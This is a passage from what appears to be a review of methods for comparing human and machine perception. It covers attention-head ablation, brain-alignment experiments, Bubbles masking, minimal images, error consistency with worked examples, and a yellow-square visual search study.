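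A head's layer therefore seems to matter a great deal. The random removals in the main experiment matched the number of heads but not their layers, so removing the novelty heads may have looked harmless partly because the top-ranked ones were in less critical layers. Nobody has yet ranked heads directly by how well their attention matches human gaze, then compared removing the top-ranked heads with removing other heads from the same layers.

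Setting a head's output to zero is also an imprecise test. If several heads do the same job, removing one may change nothing even though the model was using it. Removing many heads can push the rest of the model into states that never occurred in training. Some of the drop in performance would then come from those unfamiliar states rather than from losing what the heads contributed.

The human data are limited to one kind of puzzle, eight patterns and a single EEG measure averaged over the group. The EEG signal may reflect how people inspected the icons or how hard they found a pattern, as well as how they solved it. Recordings from other electrodes or a brain scanner might have matched different attention heads in the model.

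A head may matter to a model's performance without supplying the information its profile suggests. Heads that attended to repeated symbols tended to have high concept scores, so they might have been building the model's representation of the pattern. After the researchers removed 130 of these heads, the model answered fewer puzzles correctly, but a simple classifier could still identify the pattern from later heads' outputs every time.

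### Evidence that brain alignment matters

Other experiments have found a closer link between a model's resemblance to the brain and its performance. AlKhamissi and colleagues picked out units in language models with a technique neuroscientists use to find the language areas of a person's brain. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) reports that removing those units significantly impaired the models on language tasks. Pinier and colleagues add that the units aligned more closely with the brain than random units did.

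These units therefore resembled the brain and mattered to the model's performance. But the technique selected them for responding to language, not for resembling brain activity. Such units could easily predict activity in the brain's language areas and be necessary for language tasks, even if most brain-aligned units were not necessary.

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) directly changed brain alignment, which is how well a model's internal representations predict people's brain activity. They trained small versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama to lose this alignment while still predicting words well. They measured alignment using brain scans of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* or stories from a radio programme.

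As a control, other copies of the models went through the same training with the brain scans in shuffled order, so the scans no longer matched the text. Any damage from the procedure itself should therefore have affected both groups. The researchers compared only pairs of models that were similarly good at predicting words but differed significantly in brain alignment.

The misaligned models did worse overall on more than 200 tests of grammar, meaning and other aspects of language. The effect was clear for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance with *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent with the radio stories. Models trained to improve their predictions of brain activity also beat the controls in every setting, though the original models, which had none of this training, still did better in some.

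This is good evidence that information which predicts brain activity is also useful for language, but weaker evidence that the models process language as people do. Brain activity during reading depends on a text's meaning and grammar, so a model that can no longer predict it has probably lost some information about meaning and grammar. But a model could hold the same information as a brain and use it quite differently.

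The tests also measured what information the models contained, by training simple classifiers on their internal representations. Pinier and colleagues measured whether models still gave the right answers. Their experiment with repetition heads shows that a model can keep the information while its accuracy falls. They think their results don't necessarily conflict with Merlin and Toneva's, because changing representations throughout a model is a different test from removing the heads that best match one brain signal.

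A third approach adds structure from the brain. In *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) added seven small modules to each of three models that process video, sound and text, with one module for each of seven large brain networks. They trained each module on questions about clips from the sitcom *Friends* that had mainly engaged the corresponding network in viewers. After further training on five unrelated benchmarks, models with these modules beat models with randomly initialised ones in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other, with an average advantage of 3.26 points.

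But the random modules were not trained on *Friends*, so the advantage could come from the extra questions rather than from sorting them by brain network. A stricter control would train the modules on the same questions, sorted into seven groups at random.

Zhang and colleagues also broke the models' internal activity down into many separate features and set to zero the ones that best predicted brain responses. All three models became worse at predicting brain activity, but only one lost accuracy on a benchmark, dropping 9.6 points. The other two may not have needed those features to answer the questions, or other features may have compensated.

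## Experiments that change what people and models see

Researchers can't remove parts of a person as they can with a model, but they can change the picture shown to both and check whether their answers change in the same way.

If a person and a model share a decision process, changing the features that process uses should affect both answers alike, and changing anything else should affect neither. Checking whether their answers change in this way is a stricter test than comparing attention maps. For example, it can distinguish the AND rule for diagnosing disease from the OR rule, even though their maps were identical for a patient with both signs.

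Passing such a test does not prove that a model uses the same process as people. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) gives the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two programs that sort any list into the same order by different steps. Even so, each new kind of change that affects people and a model alike rules out some of the ways they might differ.

### Finding the features behind a decision

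Removing parts of an object can show which ones people need to recognize it. *Object Recognition in Mental Representations* uses the example of a hammer. The head alone still looks like a hammer, but the handle alone could belong to many tools.

In 2001, Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns introduced a systematic version of this idea, called Bubbles. A person sees a picture through a mask with a few small, soft-edged holes in random places and answers a question about it, such as whether a face is male or female. The holes move on every trial. After many trials, the researchers compute a score for each location $i$:

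$$B_i = \frac{\text{correct answers with } i \text{ visible}}{\text{all trials with } i \text{ visible}}$$

Suppose someone answers correctly 75% of the time overall, but 90% of the time when the mask reveals the left eye. The left eye must have helped. If accuracy is still 75% when an ear is visible, the ear probably made no difference. Unlike a gaze map, this result shows which locations affected the answers, and researchers can run the same procedure on a network. But if the answer depends on seeing two regions together, scoring each region separately may understate the importance of both, because few masks reveal them at the same time.

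In *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior*, Daube, Xu and colleagues (2021) asked whether networks and people use the same features of faces. They used reverse correlation, a related technique that varies the features themselves instead of hiding parts of the picture. A computer program generated faces with random three-dimensional shapes and surface textures. On each of 1,800 trials, 14 people saw six of these faces, chose the one most like a particular colleague and rated the similarity. If a person gave higher ratings to faces with longer noses, for example, nose length was part of how that person recognised the colleague.

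The researchers also trained five networks on about three million generated faces, then used each network's internal activity to predict people's ratings. The best predictions came from a network that had learned to redraw any face as seen from the front. The better a network predicted the ratings, the more its predictions overlapped with those based on face shape. Daube and colleagues conclude that the predictions improved because the networks' features overlapped with the ones people used.

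This goes further than comparing locations, since two faces can differ in shape at the same place in the image. But the researchers predicted each person's ratings by fitting a formula to whichever parts of the network's activity were useful, and the networks never rated any faces themselves. The result shows that the network represented the shape information people use, but not that it relied on this information for its own task. A simple statistical summary of the pixels also predicted the ratings almost as well as the best network.

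### Where recognition breaks down

Ullman and colleagues (2016) searched for the smallest pieces of a picture that people could still recognise. They kept cropping or blurring a piece until any further small reduction made most people fail to recognise it. They called these smallest recognisable pieces minimal images.

The recognition gap is the drop in recognition from a minimal image to a slightly reduced version of it. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) report in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that Ullman and colleagues found a gap of 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the models of the time. If 85% of people recognised a minimal image, a gap of 0.71 would mean that only 14% recognised the reduced version.

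The researchers chose these pieces because human recognition collapsed at them, so people were certain to show a large gap. The gap is therefore weak evidence that people depend on particular details in a way that models don't. For a fairer comparison, Funke and colleagues searched for the pieces at which a network's own recognition collapsed, and the difference between people and machines no longer held. Since both can fail abruptly, testing whether they fail at the same pieces is a better way to learn whether they need the same details.

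Funke and colleagues also tested whether people and a network, ResNet-50, could tell if a picture contained a closed outline among distracting lines. People were 88% accurate and the network 99.95%. The researchers then tested the network on 15 variations of the task without further training. It still worked on moderately sized curved outlines and on outlines with more sides, but it did little better than chance when the lines had a different colour or thickness. People were 91% accurate with white lines instead of black ones. The network's high accuracy on the original task therefore doesn't show that it had learned what a closed shape is.

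The task didn't require following a line all the way round, since a second network that could use only patches 33 pixels wide was nearly 90% accurate on the original pictures. It detected short lines with a loose end, which indicated an open outline because all the distracting lines were longer. ResNet-50 probably used something else, since it stayed accurate on some pictures where this cue failed. Funke and colleagues caution that ResNet-50's failure on the variations doesn't prove that it lacked the concept of a closed shape, but the failure does suggest that ResNet-50 solved the task differently from people.

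### Whether people and models make the same mistakes

Two systems that are both 80% accurate could fail on the same fifth of the images or on largely different ones. Geirhos and colleagues proposed error consistency to measure this. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two accuracies. If the mistakes were unrelated, the two systems would both be right or both be wrong on a share of images equal to

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

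Error consistency compares this with the observed share, $c_{\text{obs}}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A score of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means no more overlap than chance would produce.

Suppose a person and a model each label 100 images and get 80 right. By chance, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If 12 of their 20 mistakes fall on the same images, both are wrong on 12 and both are right on 72, so $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.84 and $\kappa$ is 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. If they share only four mistakes, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.68 and $\kappa$ is 0.

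Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, show that the score is easy to interpret when the person and the model are equally accurate. A model would get a $\kappa$ of 0.5 if it copied the person's success or failure on half the images and was right or wrong independently on the rest. With unequal accuracies, the score is harder to interpret. If the model got 95 images right and all five of its mistakes were among the person's 20 mistakes, $\kappa$ would be only 0.35, although the overlap could not be greater. A model that made no mistakes would score 0 against any person who made some.

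Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average error consistency was 0.331 between two people, but 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. It was 0.066 between people and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system. Between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 it was 0.711, so the two networks made very similar mistakes despite their different designs.

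Image models have since become much more accurate. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 people and 58 models on photographs altered with six kinds of unusual distortion, such as stickers covering the object or a mosaic made of other pictures. The best models matched or beat the best people. Yet error consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as in earlier studies. Li and colleagues conclude that the models became more accurate without becoming more human-like. That seems likely, but some of the low scores may come from unequal accuracy, because the best model did far better than the best person on three of the distortions.

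Klein and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier comparison of 52 models with people and confirmed its main finding, that people's errors were more consistent with each other's than with the models'. But the data weren't enough to rank the models reliably, because each model's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per person or model, at an accuracy of around 75%.

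In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) used the same human data but grouped the distortions by how difficult people found them. Models trained on both images and text were the most consistently human-like. Convolutional networks' errors were more human-like than those of vision transformers on mildly distorted pictures, but less human-like on severely distorted ones. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

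These studies did not test the frontier models of late 2026. Newer models' errors on these pictures could be more human-like, or too few for error consistency to be a useful measure.

### Exchanging the important regions

If people and a network need the same information, each should be able to recognise a picture from the parts that matter to the other. Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, tested this with the maps from the study of lighthouses, offices and deserts. They blacked out all but the most important 5% of each photograph, as ranked by one of four kinds of map: people's deliberate gaze, people's drawings, Grad-CAM, and XRAI, an attribution method that scores whole regions instead of single pixels.

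People saw a category name, then one of these fragments, and said whether the two matched. The network, a ResNet-152, had to choose from 365 categories. The table shows the results for lighthouses and windmills. In that experiment, a wrong name for a fragment of one was always the name of the other.

| Source of the visible 5% | People's errors | Network had the right category in its top five |
|---|---|---|
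| Deliberate gaze | 4.0% | 35% |
| Drawing | 4.2% | 80% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 30% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 50% |

People did equally well with the regions others had looked at and the regions others had drawn, but the network did much better with the drawn ones. The drawn regions even helped the network more than the maps meant to explain its own decisions did.

The shape of the fragments may be part of the reason. Gaze often left scattered blobs with sharp black edges, which people could ignore but may have made the network less accurate. Müller and colleagues suggest testing this with softer edges. If the network then did as well with gaze as with drawings, the difference would have come from the masking rather than from what was visible.

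People also had an easier task, since they only had to accept or reject one name. Comparing which fragments worked best for people and for the network is therefore safer than comparing their scores. For offices and dining rooms, people had the most trouble with XRAI's fragments, which often showed a chair seat or an unidentifiable dark monitor. The network couldn't recognise these rooms from any of the 5% fragments, but once the fragments covered about a quarter of the picture, it did best with XRAI's. People never saw the larger fragments, so it is unclear whether XRAI's would have helped them too.

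### Searching for a yellow square

*Human-Like Attention?* compared 1,250 people with three small Google models from 2025 on a classic search task. People and models had to say whether a display of 4 to 256 items contained a solid yellow square, or a solid yellow cube in the three-dimensional version. Half the displays contained the target. It was easy to find when everything else was blue, but harder among yellow circles and blue squares, where neither colour nor shape alone was enough to identify it.

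There were nine kinds of display, each in two and three dimensions. Across these 18 conditions, the rank correlation between people's error rates and the models' was 0.82. The models also made more errors in the conditions where people took longer to answer, with a correlation of 0.91.

The mistakes themselves were quite different. The table gives the models' average errors on displays with 256 items.

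| Other items in the display | Errors when the target was there | Errors when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow circles and blue squares | 9% or less | Over 50% |
| Textured yellow squares or cubes | About 50% | Almost none |
| Blue cubes, yellow spheres and textured yellow cubes | Up to 79% | Almost none |

In the first condition, the models tended to answer "present" whether or not the target was there. In the other two, they tended to answer "absent". People showed no such switch and were consistently more accurate when the target was absent. They usually took longer to answer "absent" because they kept looking before giving up.

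The models had to answer immediately, without reasoning first, so they could not keep looking. Larger models, or models that reason before answering, might behave differently. But the correlation of 0.82 does not mean that these three models searched as people did.

### How difficulty alone produces a correlation

The error rates behind that correlation combined displays with and without the target. A model that always answered "present", always answered "absent" or guessed at random would be wrong on about half of all displays. As the displays got harder, the error rates of models and people could therefore rise together for different reasons. The models' could rise towards 50% because the models fell back on a default answer, while people's rose because they stopped searching too soon.

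This can happen in any comparison that mixes easy and hard items. Suppose a person and a model use unrelated methods to label 100 clear photographs and 100 blurred ones. Each gets 5% of the clear photographs wrong and 40% of the blurred ones. Within each set, their mistakes overlap only by chance.

| Photographs | Accuracy of each | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
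| Clear | 95% | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0 |
| Blurred | 60% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 |
| All | 77.5% | 0.713 | 0.651 | 0.18 |

The person's and the model's error rates rise together across the two sets because blur removes information that almost any method would need. This makes error consistency 0.18 for all 200 photographs, even though knowing which blurred photographs the person got wrong doesn't help predict which ones the model got wrong. Computing error consistency separately for each level of difficulty, as Xu and colleagues did, removes much of this effect, but some photographs within a level will still be harder than others for everyone.

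It helps to compare the wrong answers that systems give, not just which questions they miss. *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) reports that models missed most of the questions that people missed, but when models got a question wrong, they rarely chose similar answers.

A person and a model can give the same wrong answer for different reasons. The person may never have noticed the visual evidence for the right answer, but a model can get the answer wrong even when its internal activity contains that evidence. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this happened in 84.4% of one vision-language model's errors and 70.0% of another's.

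A change is most informative when it should make a task easier for one method and harder for another, because general difficulty can't explain opposite effects. The search experiment included such a change between two conditions with 128 items each. In the first, the yellow square was hidden among 64 yellow circles and 63 blue squares. In the second, it was among 42 yellow circles, 43 blue squares and 42 blue circles. The second display is more varied, but someone who ignores everything blue has only 43 items to check instead of 65. The second condition was easier than the first for people but harder for the models. The researchers think that people searched only the yellow items and that the models did not.
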